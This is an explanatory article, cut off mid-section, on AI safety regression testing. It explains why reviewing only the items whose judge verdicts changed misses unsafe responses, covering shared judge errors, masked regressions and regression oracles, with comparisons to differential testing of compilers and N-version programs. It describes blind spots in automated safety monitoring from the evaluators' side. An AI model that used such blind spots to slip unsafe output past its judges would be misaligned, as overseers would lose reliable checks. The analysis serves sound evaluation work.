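# What delta-only review misses in AI safety regression testing

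## How safety regression tests work and why reviewers look only at changes

A safety regression test is a fixed set of prompts that a developer runs on the old and new versions of an AI model to see whether safety got worse. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun the same tests after changing their code, often to check that bugs they already fixed have not come back. Language model developers often retrain, compress and replace their models, and a change that improves answers to one kind of request can worsen answers to another.

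The developer sends every prompt to both versions. Typical prompts are requests for help with an attack, conversations in which the user hints at self-harm, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals. An automated judge, usually another language model, gives each response a verdict of safe or unsafe. The verdict may be wrong, so it has to stay separate from the true label, which is the label a careful reference review would give (though reference reviewers make mistakes too). People read some of the responses, and someone then decides whether to release the new version.

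OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in September, includes a test of this kind. OpenAI compared how often GPT-6 Astra and two predecessors refused a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models had produced to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI also warned that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so most scores in older reports are not comparable with the new ones. A fair comparison therefore needs the same judge, with the same instructions, for both versions.

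Companies that build products on someone else's model have a harder time, because they may not know when the model has changed. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, pointed out that a provider can replace the model behind a service without any visible change to the service. OpenAI had done this twice with its gpt-3.5-turbo model by November 2023. To see what such updates do, the researchers took five GPT-3.5 models and treated each of the ten possible pairs as an update. They had the models label 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub as toxic or non-toxic, and tried four wordings of the instruction.

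Accuracy fell in 58.8 percent of the combinations of prompt and update. Overall, 10.9 percent of predictions went from right to wrong, and even when an update raised accuracy, it broke at least one formerly correct prediction in 87.9 percent of cases. One update raised a detailed prompt's accuracy by 7.7 points on the Civil Comments data but still broke 1.8 percent of the predictions that had been right. On the GitHub data, 90 percent of the regressions fell on toxic discussions, the content a moderation filter is meant to catch, though these made up only 42.5 percent of the set. The percentages are specific to these old models, but the case for comparing versions item by item does not depend on the exact numbers, because total accuracy can rise while individual answers get worse.

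### The table of old and new verdicts

Once the judge has finished, each prompt has two verdicts, which can combine in four ways. The letters stand for the number of prompts in each cell.

| | New verdict: safe | New verdict: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old verdict: safe** | *a* (unchanged) | *b* (changed, apparently for the worse) |
| **Old verdict: unsafe** | *c* (changed, apparently for the better) | *d* (unchanged) |

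A prompt is a changed item if its two responses got different verdicts and an unchanged item if they got the same verdict. The two responses to an unchanged item may still be worded completely differently.

The old version has *c* + *d* unsafe verdicts and the new one has *b* + *d*, so the difference between new and old is *b* − *c*. Only items whose verdicts changed affect this difference, and when *b* equals *c* the score does not change, however large the two numbers are.

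### Two forms of delta-only review

In delta-only review, people review only the items that changed, or start a review only when the total score changes. These two practices miss different problems.

Under the first approach, people look at individual results only after an overall score drops. Langfuse's *LLM regression testing*, a guide from a maker of evaluation tools, describes an automatic gate for changes to an application. The application answers a fixed dataset, a judge and some simple code checks score the answers, and the gate blocks the change if an average score falls below a threshold. In the guide's example, the developers open a comparison view to find out which ten items broke only after an average drops from 0.86 to 0.71.

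Laboratories also use totals to decide what to examine. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from real traffic, rather than a fixed set of prompts, and had the new model regenerate the last reply. It labelled the results automatically and compared the rate of violations in each category with a similar simulation for GPT-5.5. By OpenAI's test, two changes were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of responses, and disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. OpenAI discussed the rise, found that the model still met its safety bar, and concluded that the result did not materially change the overall risk. In the later GPT-6 report, OpenAI noted a drop in the hate category of its image tests and added only that it was not statistically significant.

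The second habit is to look at every item whose verdict flipped, whether or not the total changed. Current tools make this easy. *Compare experiments*, from the documentation for Braintrust, another evaluation product, explains how to line up two runs and colour the regressions red and the improvements green. The user can then filter the table to show only one group and see what broke "without scanning every row". LangChain's *How to compare experiment results* describes nearly the same screen, with buttons that show only the runs that got better or worse.

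Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) formalize this comparison in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models. They define the drift between two versions as the probability that a request gets a different outcome from each. Possible outcomes include answering, abstaining and passing the case to a person. If the outcomes are safe and unsafe verdicts, their statistic is (*b* + *c*) divided by the number of prompts. They do not treat a value above zero as a failure, since some changes are improvements. They write that the statistic is useful because it "identifies the requests that need inspection".

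### The case for looking only at changes

Human review is the expensive part of the procedure. A judge can label thousands of responses in the time a specialist needs for a handful, and some of those responses require someone who knows biology or clinical practice. Abbas and colleagues calculate the cost of human review as the probability that a request needs it multiplied by its price. They argue that it should go to cases where the expected reduction in harm justifies the delay and labour. Their formula is meant for live systems, but the same calculation applies before a release.

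Most items do not change, at least when the update is small. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves on up to 25,282 test questions. Most of the compressed versions scored differently from the original on 3 to 13 percent of the questions. Rerunning the same model with the same command changed 1.3 percent of the scores because of hardware rounding errors, and other hardware or software changes that should make no difference changed up to 2.8 percent. If 9 percent of the 25,282 scores change, a reviewer who opens only the changed items reads about 2,300 pairs of answers and skips about 23,000. An update from one generation of models to the next can change a larger share, as the GPT-3.5 figures suggest.

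New faults are also most likely to appear among changed items. Suppose a prompt's old response was safe and the judge labeled it safe, and suppose the judge catches nine out of ten responses that turn unsafe. Then nine out of ten new faults on such prompts land in cell *b*, which is usually a small fraction of the table, so an hour of reading there will turn up far more of them than an hour spent on random prompts. Even a flip caused by a judge error is useful because it reveals a kind of response that the judge handles badly.

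There is also no good way to pick the fragile items in advance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested warning signs such as the old model's confidence margin and the drift in a model's internal representations, and found that no single sign worked across multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tests. Ma and colleagues had similarly found that 63.8 percent of their regressions happened on inputs where the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs, so its apparent certainty did not protect against regression. Running every item and then reading those whose results flipped avoids the need to guess.

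With about one prediction in nine going from right to wrong, Ma and colleagues called it "intractable" to treat each data point as its own test. They proposed tracking accuracy over slices, which are groups of related inputs such as toxic comments about politics, and raising an alarm when accuracy on any slice falls by more than a set amount. This is the first form of delta-only review, applied to many small totals instead of one large one.

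### McNemar's test

The strongest argument for ignoring unchanged items is statistical. Two versions that answer the same prompts do not give independent results, because a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. In *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, McNemar (1947) derived a test for the difference between two percentages in this situation, and statisticians still use it for paired yes-or-no outcomes.

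It works as follows. If the two versions have the same underlying rate of unsafe verdicts, a changed item is as likely to have gone one way as the other. The number *b* should then behave like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

When there is no real difference, this quantity approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so a large value is evidence that the rates differ. When few items have changed, reviewers can compute the coin-toss probability exactly.

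*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example with two methods and 20 problems. Both methods solve 7 and both fail on 4. Of the other 9, the new method solves 8 that the old one failed and fails 1 that the old one solved. If a fair coin toss decided which method solved each of those 9, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1, in either direction, would occur about 3.9 percent of the time. That figure would be the same if the methods agreed on 11,000 problems instead of 11. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that the pairs on which two measurements agree "carry no information about a difference between them".

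Based on this rule, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, because for detecting a decline such items "add cost, but no signal". To see why, let *N* be the number of items, *p* the share that flips, and *δ* the difference in accuracy. If the two versions are equally good, the variance of the measured difference is *p*/*N*, so the signal-to-noise ratio is *δ*√(*N*/*p*). Deleting every unchanged item shrinks the sample to *Np*, increases the difference to *δ*/*p*, and raises the flip rate to 1. The new ratio is √(*Np*) × *δ*/*p*, which equals the old one.

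Removing inert questions works less cleanly in practice than in the algebra, because some questions that look inert can still flip. Researchers ran one model ten times, with a little randomness, on a test of 12,032 questions, and the scores on 5,604 of them never changed. When they dropped those questions, they kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips found in one compressed version of the model and 1,662 of the 1,864 found in another, losing about 14% and 11% of the real flips.

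The test depends on the direction of the flips as well as their number. In the same study, one compressed version flipped 8.7 percent of all items, but its gains and losses almost balanced, and the test found no decline. Another version flipped 9.0 percent and had about 200 more losses than gains, an imbalance that chance alone would produce about twice in 100,000 tries.

Reviewers can ignore unchanged items when testing whether accuracy changed, but Kübler and colleagues noted that those items matter for measuring the actual level of accuracy. Their benchmarks also had answer keys or fixed scoring rules. A safety regression test usually has no answer key for free-form responses, so it relies on a judge's verdicts instead. McNemar's test then compares how often the judge calls each version's responses unsafe, which reflects how often they are unsafe only to the extent that the verdicts are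 correct.

### Three premises

To go from "these are the changed items" to "these are the items that need a person", the developer has to accept three premises.

Delta-only review assumes that the earlier verdicts were correct. If they were, an item with the same verdict as last time needs no second look. The old verdict serves as a test oracle, the software-testing term for whatever decides whether an observed output is correct. Evidently AI, which makes evaluation tools, advises its users to evaluate the judge before they rely on it. A developer who has done so has some support for the assumption, though not for each verdict. The assumption fails when there is persistent judge error, meaning the judge is wrong in the same way about both versions' responses to a prompt.

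Delta-only review also relies on the assumption that an unchanged verdict means unchanged safety. But a verdict with two values is a coarse summary of several paragraphs of text. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their own drift statistic cannot detect a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, and they recommend pairing it with a separate correctness score. The failure here is a masked regression, in which a response goes from safe to unsafe but the verdict does not change.

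Finally, delta-only review assumes that the changes it finds are the only changes. Compensating changes, which go in opposite directions and leave the total score roughly where it was, break this assumption. A developer who watches the total relies on the assumption most heavily, because an unchanged total gives no reason to open a single response. Someone who reads every flip will see *b* and *c* even when they are equal, but will still miss changes within the two unchanged cells.

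## What a test oracle is and what happens when the previous verdict serves as one

A test oracle is a way to decide whether a program's output is right. For a function that sorts a list, a few lines of code can check the result. For a climate model, there may be nothing to compare the output with, because people built the model to find out something they did not know. Testers call this the oracle problem.

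Elaine Weyuker set out the problem in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, quote her description of programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Asking an expert can help, but Weyuker warned that experts sometimes accept a wrong answer because it looks plausible. Safety reviewers run the same risk when a model gives a fluent, confident answer about drug doses.

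### Classes of oracle

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups. Their survey covers ordinary software, so the last column below is only an analogy.

| Class | What the decision rests on | Publications | Rough equivalent in a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal description of correct behaviour | 317 | A coded rule that a response must contain no credit card number |
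| Derived | Documentation, earlier runs or another version of the program | 245 | The old version's verdict |
| Implicit | Faults that are obvious in almost any program, such as a crash | 76 | An empty response or an error message |
| Human | A person's judgment, where no automatic oracle exists | 56 | A specialist who reads the response |

A regression oracle treats a previous version's behaviour as the expected behaviour. It is a derived oracle, as is the comparison of independently written programs. According to the survey, regression testing assumes that "the previous version can serve as an oracle for existing functionality".

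Whether that assumption holds depends on why the program changed. If programmers only fixed a bug, the old oracle remains valid for everything the program was already supposed to do. If they added a feature, they have to add expectations for it. If the requirements changed, the old oracle is wrong for every input the change affects, and testers must replace it for those inputs. An AI developer that revises its safety policy between releases has changed the requirements, and OpenAI's warning about comparing scores across reports concerns such revisions.

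A language model that acts as a judge does not fit neatly into the four classes. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes an oracle or serves as one, and classified them by what a person could point to when defending a verdict. They found seven such sources of authority, including a written specification, the existing code, a previous version and, new since the older survey, what the model learned in training. "LLM-as-a-judge" is not on the list because it describes how someone obtains a verdict, not why anyone should trust it. The judge's authority comes from the written policy if it applies a detailed one, and from its training if it receives only the question "Is this response safe?"

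The review does not cover tests of language models themselves, but its question is a good one to ask about a safety test. A developer who reviews only changes can defend an unchanged "safe" verdict by citing the previous verdict. If nobody reviewed that one either, the developer can cite only the judge.

### Sound and complete oracles

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) extends an older theory of testing and provides formal terms for discussing test oracles. The older theory allowed only one oracle per system and required so little of it that an oracle that passed every program on every test would have met the definition.

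Let *t* be a test, *p* a program and *s* the specification. The specification here is the ideal standard of correct behaviour, which may differ from any document that tries to describe it. Write correct(*t*, *p*, *s*) when the program does what the specification requires on that test, and *o*(*t*, *p*) when the oracle passes it. Then:

- An oracle is **sound** if *o*(*t*, *p*) ⇒ correct(*t*, *p*, *s*). Whatever passes is correct.
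- An oracle is **complete** if correct(*t*, *p*, *s*) ⇒ *o*(*t*, *p*). Whatever is correct passes.

An oracle that is both sound and complete is perfect. Either property is easy to get and useless on its own, because an oracle can be complete by passing everything or sound by failing everything.

Real oracles can be both incomplete and unsound. An oracle is incomplete if it fails a correct program, for example by requiring exactly 1⅓ when 1.3334 is precise enough. It is unsound if it passes a faulty program, which can happen when it checks only some of the program's outputs. Staats and colleagues wrote that oracles are rarely sound in practice, and they declined to assume soundness in their own analysis.

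In a safety test, a verdict of safe counts as a pass, so a miss (an unsafe response judged safe) violates soundness, and a false alarm (a safe response judged unsafe) violates completeness. Barr and colleagues define both properties by comparison with an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know this ground truth except in trivial cases. Safety testers use a careful reference review instead.

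### A regression oracle checks sameness

Suppose a shop must charge 20 percent tax on the price after any discount, and the first version of its software forgets the discount.

```python
def tax_v1(price, discount):
    return price * 0.20               # wrong: ignores the discount

expected = tax_v1(100, 10)            # records 20.0

def tax_v2(price, discount):          # rewritten, same mistake
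    rate = 0.20
    return rate * price

def tax_v3(price, discount):          # correct: gives 18.0
    return (price - discount) * 0.20

assert tax_v2(100, 10) == expected    # passes
assert tax_v3(100, 10) == expected    # fails
```

The second version contains the old mistake and passes. The third version charges the right tax and fails.

The same thing happens with any recorded output. If the old output was right and is the only right one, the test passes exactly when the new output is right, so the oracle is perfect on that input. If the old output was wrong, every pass is a wrong answer and every right answer fails. The oracle is then neither sound nor complete, and rerunning the test will not reveal this.

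Programmers often automate the recording step with snapshot tests. On the first run, the tool saves the program's output, such as a rendered web page, and on later runs it checks the new output against the saved copy. A programmer has to compare them only if they differ, and then either repairs the code or approves the new output as the next snapshot.

Delta-only review applies the same rule to a verdict instead of the tax. It has one advantage over the failing assertion above, because when a verdict changes, a person reviews the item and may well recognise a correct fix. But if both versions make the same mistake, the verdict doesn't change and that person never sees the item.

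### Tests that record existing faults

Test generators have long had this weakness. EvoSuite, a widely used tool for Java, bases its assertions (the lines that specify what a result should be) on the program's current behavior. Researchers hoped that language models would do better, since a model can infer what the programmer meant from a function's name and comments.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested this with code from 24 Java repositories. They asked four models whether an assertion was correct and combined correct or faulty code with a correct or a wrong assertion, using up to 1,000 examples of each combination. "Correct" always meant correct for the original, fault-free code. A model that grasped the intention would therefore give the same answer whichever version of the code it saw. When the models could read the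 whole class and its documentation, they gave the right answer this often, in percent:

| Model | Correct assertion, correct code | Correct assertion, faulty code | Wrong assertion, correct code | Wrong assertion, faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2 | 39.0 | 81.1 | 96.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3 | 37.2 | 62.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 | 46.6 | 66.3 | 77.5 |
| Codestral | 80.6 | 72.0 | 48.4 | 77.0 |

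All four models accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty, and the researchers concluded that the models mostly follow actual behaviour. But the right-hand columns show that with faulty code the models also rejected more of the wrong assertions, so part of the effect may be that odd-looking code made them reject assertions of every kind. In a separate set of developer-written tests, replacing the descriptive names of tests and variables with labels like "test0" and "var1" cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.5 to 47.1 percent, which suggests that much of what the model inferred about intentions came from the names.

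Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the damage more directly in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python problems. They kept the faulty solutions that passed at least half of the reference tests and chose the hardest to catch for each task. The models then wrote tests for these programs. The researchers counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

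Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone detected 25 percent of the faults. Tests it wrote in the same conversation, after the faulty code, detected about 14 percent. Showing a model the description along with the code raised detection by only 1.9 points over showing it the code alone, and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not eliminate the difference either. The tests written from the description often exercised the faulty behaviour less than the other tests did, so coverage of that behaviour does not explain their advantage. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the quality of the assertions, though they did not measure that separately.

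In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) examine what happens to such tests afterwards. They planted small faults in the code changed by 145 past updates to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries. They kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed but a language model could detect with a purpose-written test. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote regression tests from the old code and the faulty new code, without seeing the correct version.

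Depending on the library, 8.4 to 16.9 percent of the generated tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone repaired it. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed it. The rest passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, which made ordinary calls crash. The generated test asserted that such a call should raise an error.

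Part of this imbalance arises because most test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and rewrite or discard the rest. A test that reveals a fault in that code must fail, so the generators don't keep it. The researchers could count such tests only because they saved the ones that failed.

They then followed 2,480 pairs, each made up of a fault and a test that enforced it, through later changes to the libraries. At the end, 83 to 91 percent of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the other pairs dropped out because a programmer had rewritten the relevant code. In seven cases a generated test began to catch the fault, each time because later code happened to crash on it. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36 percent of the faults in SciPy, but only 6 percent in Qiskit and 8 percent in pandas.

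The faults were artificial, and one small model wrote all the tests, so a stronger model's tests might enforce fewer of them. Whether a wrong expectation persists is less likely to depend on the model, because once it is in the test suite, it stays there until a person questions it or the code around it disappears.

Taking the expected result from a source other than the code helps. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) reports a pilot with ten real bugs in which five models received a plain-language business requirement and no code. The resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the existing program. However, an independent source doesn't guarantee a good oracle. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), oracles based on a written specification improved detection, but the corrected tests found at most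 about 30 percent of the faults, even with inputs that triggered them.

### How testers assess an oracle

Testers can assess an oracle directly by collecting cases with known answers and counting its errors. A false negative is a fault it passes, and a false positive is correct behaviour it fails. Testers need both rates because an oracle that always gives the same verdict will have a rate of zero for one of them. In the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, researchers reported oracles that were too weak to catch faults in 38 studies and oracles that were too strict in 11. The difference might reflect what the researchers looked for as much as how common each problem is.

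Mutation testing produces many cases with known answers. A tool makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small planted fault, such as "size > 0" changed to "size > 1". A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. A mutant that no test kills survives. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them.

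In the study of the three Python libraries, the existing tests killed 58.6 percent of usable mutants in SciPy, 54.0 percent in Qiskit and 16.0 percent in pandas. Many of the surviving mutants revealed real gaps in the tests. Given up to eight attempts, a language model wrote tests that killed about 41 percent of the survivors in SciPy and Qiskit and 72 percent in pandas.

A low mutation score can mean that the inputs never reach the fault, or that they reach it and the oracle fails to detect it. Staats and colleagues therefore treat mutation testing as a joint check on tests and oracle, and they use a tiny program to show how much the two depend on each other. The program should store each input and output it one step later, but it doubles the number by mistake. An oracle that checks only the output misses the fault on every one-step test, even if testers run all 100 possible inputs, while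 a single random two-step test exposes it 99 percent of the time. If the oracle also checks the stored number, the full set of one-step tests is certain to expose the fault. By the same logic, adding more safety prompts does not make up for a judge that cannot recognise a certain kind of harm.

Mutation has advantages, but researchers seldom use it to validate oracles written by language models. Only 13 of the 83 studies in the review did so, while 52 compared the new oracle with an existing trusted one. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is easier to measure but a poor substitute. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage measured on buggy code is a weak predictor of whether the tests will detect the bug.

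With a regression oracle, a mutation score also fails to show whether the recorded output is correct. The tool plants faults in the current program, and the oracle detects departures from that program's behavior. In the tax example, changing the rate from 0.20 to 0.21 gives 21.0 instead of the recorded 20.0, so the test kills the mutant. Replacing the multiplication with an addition gives 100.2, and the test kills that mutant too. The test scores two out of two even though the recorded tax is wrong. It would also kill a mutant that correctly subtracted the discount, and that kill would count toward its score.

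To check whether an oracle accepts wrong behaviour, testers need cases whose right answers they know. Charoosaei and colleagues treated the developers' code as correct and showed the model only the damaged version. A safety team can similarly plant responses that reviewers know to be unsafe and check whether the judge flags them.

### Two oracles, one on top of the other

An AI safety regression test with delta-only review uses two oracles. The first is the judge, which passes a response if it labels it safe. The second is the previous verdict, which passes the new verdict if the two match, even if both are "unsafe". No person reads the items whose verdicts match.

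Matching verdicts on the old and new responses show neither that safety stayed the same nor that the judge was right. If the two responses have the same true label, the verdicts are either both right or both wrong. If one response is safe and the other is not, exactly one verdict is wrong. Checking the old verdict rules out some of these cases, but someone still has to read the new response. For example, if a reviewer confirms that the old response was safe, a matching new verdict is right only if the new response is safe too.

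The first version of a model has no predecessor to differ from, so a delta-only review would include none of its verdicts. Unless the developer reviews some of them separately, every later comparison depends on labels that no person checked. Programmers can at least look at a snapshot when they create it, but a judge can produce ten thousand verdicts overnight, and all of them can serve as the baseline for the next release the following morning.

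Suppose the judge calls an unsafe response safe in the first release and repeats the mistake in the next three. The prompt now appears to have a good history of four safe verdicts, but they all come from the same judge applying the same instructions, and nobody has read any of the responses. Whoever reviews the fifth release inherits the safe label and can't tell from the record that nobody has checked it.

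Even with a better judge, the item may go unreviewed. If the developer replaces the judge before the fifth release and compares its verdicts with the stored old ones, the prompt's verdict changes from safe to unsafe. This looks like a new regression, although the model has behaved the same way all along, but a reviewer will at least open the item and can discover the old mistake. If the developer makes the fairer comparison by running the new judge on both versions' responses, both verdicts are unsafe. The item moves from one unchanged cell of the table to the other, and under delta-only review it still goes unread.

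## What comparing two systems can and cannot reveal

Differential testing compares a program with others that do the same job, rather than with its own past output. The tester runs two or more systems on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A generator writes a random C program, several compilers translate it, and the tester runs the results. If the compiler under test crashes or never finishes, or if the outputs differ, the tester has a candidate bug. The testing software discards the case if all the outputs match.

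With this method, nobody has to work out by hand what a random program should print. A machine can run millions of tests, and people look only at the few that produce a difference. McKeeman's tests exposed one compiler that could not read a number with too many leading zeros and another that rejected the valid expression 1==1==1. Some differences are false alarms, because the C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler and two compilers can differ while both are right.

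McKeeman turned to other compilers because, he wrote, knowing that a result has not changed "serves no purpose unless the result is known to be correct". Agreement between systems has a similar limit. Suppose several systems receive an input whose correct output is *y*, and a fault makes them all return the same wrong output *w*. Their outputs match, just as they would if every system had returned *y*, so a rule that checks only whether outputs match cannot distinguish the two cases. Adding another system helps only if it returns something other than *w*.

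How often wrong outputs match depends partly on how many wrong outputs are possible. Two programs that miscalculate a number will often get different results, which shows that at least one is wrong. But a judge that can only output "safe" or "unsafe" has just one way to be wrong about an unsafe response, so two judges that are both wrong about it must agree.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input. They proposed N-version programming, in which several people or teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Some also suggested testing such programs by running two of them on many cases and assuming that any output they agreed on was right.

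*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of this hope. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

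The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some joint failures would happen by chance even if the programs failed independently. Let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the programs' individual failure rates. Under independence, the probability that no program fails on a given input is *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇). The probability that exactly one fails, *P*₁, is the sum of *P*₀*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all the programs. The probability that two or more fail is therefore 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, which gives about 126 expected joint failures over a million inputs. The actual number was ten times as large, 100.51 standard deviations above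 the expected number. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. That mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

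Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the programming process casual. They said a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults, and cited a UCLA study of six programs in which only one identical pair was found among the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance.

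In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had not tested independence. Their own programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported a failure rate. A NASA study of 20 programs, which used a method close to UCLA's and had Kelly on its team, had also rejected independence. They argued that counting identical faults was not enough, because quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, had caused failures on the same inputs. They stressed that they had concluded only that independence did not hold for the particular problem they had studied.

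The reply is convincing on independence, but one of Joseph's objections matters for testing. He argued that programs that fail together defeat a vote only if their wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no usable output has also failed, which is the right standard for an aircraft. In testing, however, two different wrong outputs are useful because the difference reveals a fault. A comparison would therefore have caught some of the 1,255 joint failures.

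### How shared errors slow down testing

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, found that faults causing identical wrong outputs in the 27-program experiment rarely affected exactly the same inputs. More often, two such faults caused the same wrong output on some inputs and separate failures on others, and the separate failures exposed them. Before this closer analysis, the experiment had suggested that comparison would be a dangerous way to test critical software.

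The report models this for two programs. Let *p* be the probability that a random test triggers a fault in one of them. The overlap ratio, *r*, is the share of those failures in which the other program gives the same wrong output. With a perfect oracle, testers would find the fault after 1/*p* tests on average. With comparison, they can find it directly only when a test triggers it and the outputs differ, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*p* per test. They may also find the other program's fault first, and once they fix it, the outputs will differ whenever a test triggers the remaining fault.

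In the worst case, the other program's fault never appears alone, and the search takes 1/(1 − *r*) times as long as with a perfect oracle. If both faults appear alone equally often, it takes (2 − *r*)/(2 − 2*r*) times as long.

| Overlap ratio *r* | Search time, equally visible faults | Search time, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.98 | 25.5 times | 50 times |
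| 1 | Never found | Never found |

Testers with a perfect oracle need about 3 million tests for a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects one input in a million. With an overlap of 0.98, comparison needs about 150 million in the worst case. That may be acceptable if a computer generates and runs the tests, and Knight concluded that comparison is nearly as good as a perfect oracle unless the overlap is very close to 1. In one nuclear reactor protection system, engineers ran an automatic comparison after all their other checks and found 18 more errors, about 14 percent of the total.

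The model assumes an endless supply of new inputs, but a safety regression test has a fixed set of prompts. If two judges are both wrong about a stored response, rerunning them on it will usually give the same result. The test then misses that error permanently, instead of catching it later as the model predicts.

Knight also criticized an argument that, because two programs disagree more often than they make the same error, their agreement is good evidence that they are correct. Disagreements may be more common when testing starts, but testers fix the faults that cause them, so a growing share of the remaining faults are common to both programs. Eventually the programs may always agree and still make the same errors. Agreement therefore becomes weaker evidence the longer a team relies on comparison.

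### Compilers and versions of one model

Compilers are probably the best case for differential testing. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a generator of random C programs that the team used to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. They designed it to generate programs with a single correct result on the machines they compared, which meant working around 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour in the C standard.

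They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result, let alone a majority of compilers. They knew of Knight and Leveson's findings and suggested that their own differed because most compiler bugs occur in the stages that transform an internal representation of the program, and these representations vary a lot between compilers.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they would not have noticed a wrong result that every compiler shared. But they checked the failing programs by hand, so they would have noticed if two compilers shared a wrong result and a third did not. They never found such a case, so errors common to all the compilers are probably rare too.

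Two versions of one system don't have such separate origins. Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 engineers at Google for *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*. Many teams there run an old and a new version of a system on the same data and compare the outputs. They assume the old version is free of bugs and use it as a regression oracle. The engineers liked seeing how a change affected unfamiliar parts of a system, and they used the method alongside other tests, but they complained of slow runs and noisy differences.

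Delta-only review misses faults that both versions of a language model share. This is a problem when a developer also takes agreement between the versions as a sign that the responses are safe. A new version may start from the old one's weights or learn from much of the same data, so it can inherit the old one's mistakes. If the only aim is to find new faults, missing these doesn't matter, since a shared fault is not a regression.

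Related models can make very similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison of a Llama 3.1 text model and a Llama 3.2 model that also handles images and seems to build on the first. When both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. A safety regression test adds another shared source of error because it uses the same judge for both versions.

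### Adding a second judge

One common remedy is differential testing of the judges, which means adding a judge from another company and having people review the responses on which the two disagree. Unlike delta-only review, this can flag an item even when neither judge's verdict changed between the old response and the new one, because the judges can still disagree with each other.

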